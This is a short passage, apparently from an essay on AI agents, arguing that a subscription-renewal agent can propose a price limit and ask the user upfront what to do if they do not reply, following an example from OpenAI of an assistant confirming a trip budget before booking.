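Neither set of principles can specify how much more the user would pay, whether the agent may cancel, which services must never lapse or what to do if the user doesn't reply. These all depend on what the user has said. In OpenAI's example of a business trip, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour time limit and asks the user to correct them before it books anything. A renewal agent could do the same on the first day. It could propose a price limit and also ask, "If I ask about a higher price and you don't answer, should I pay for one more month or let it end?"
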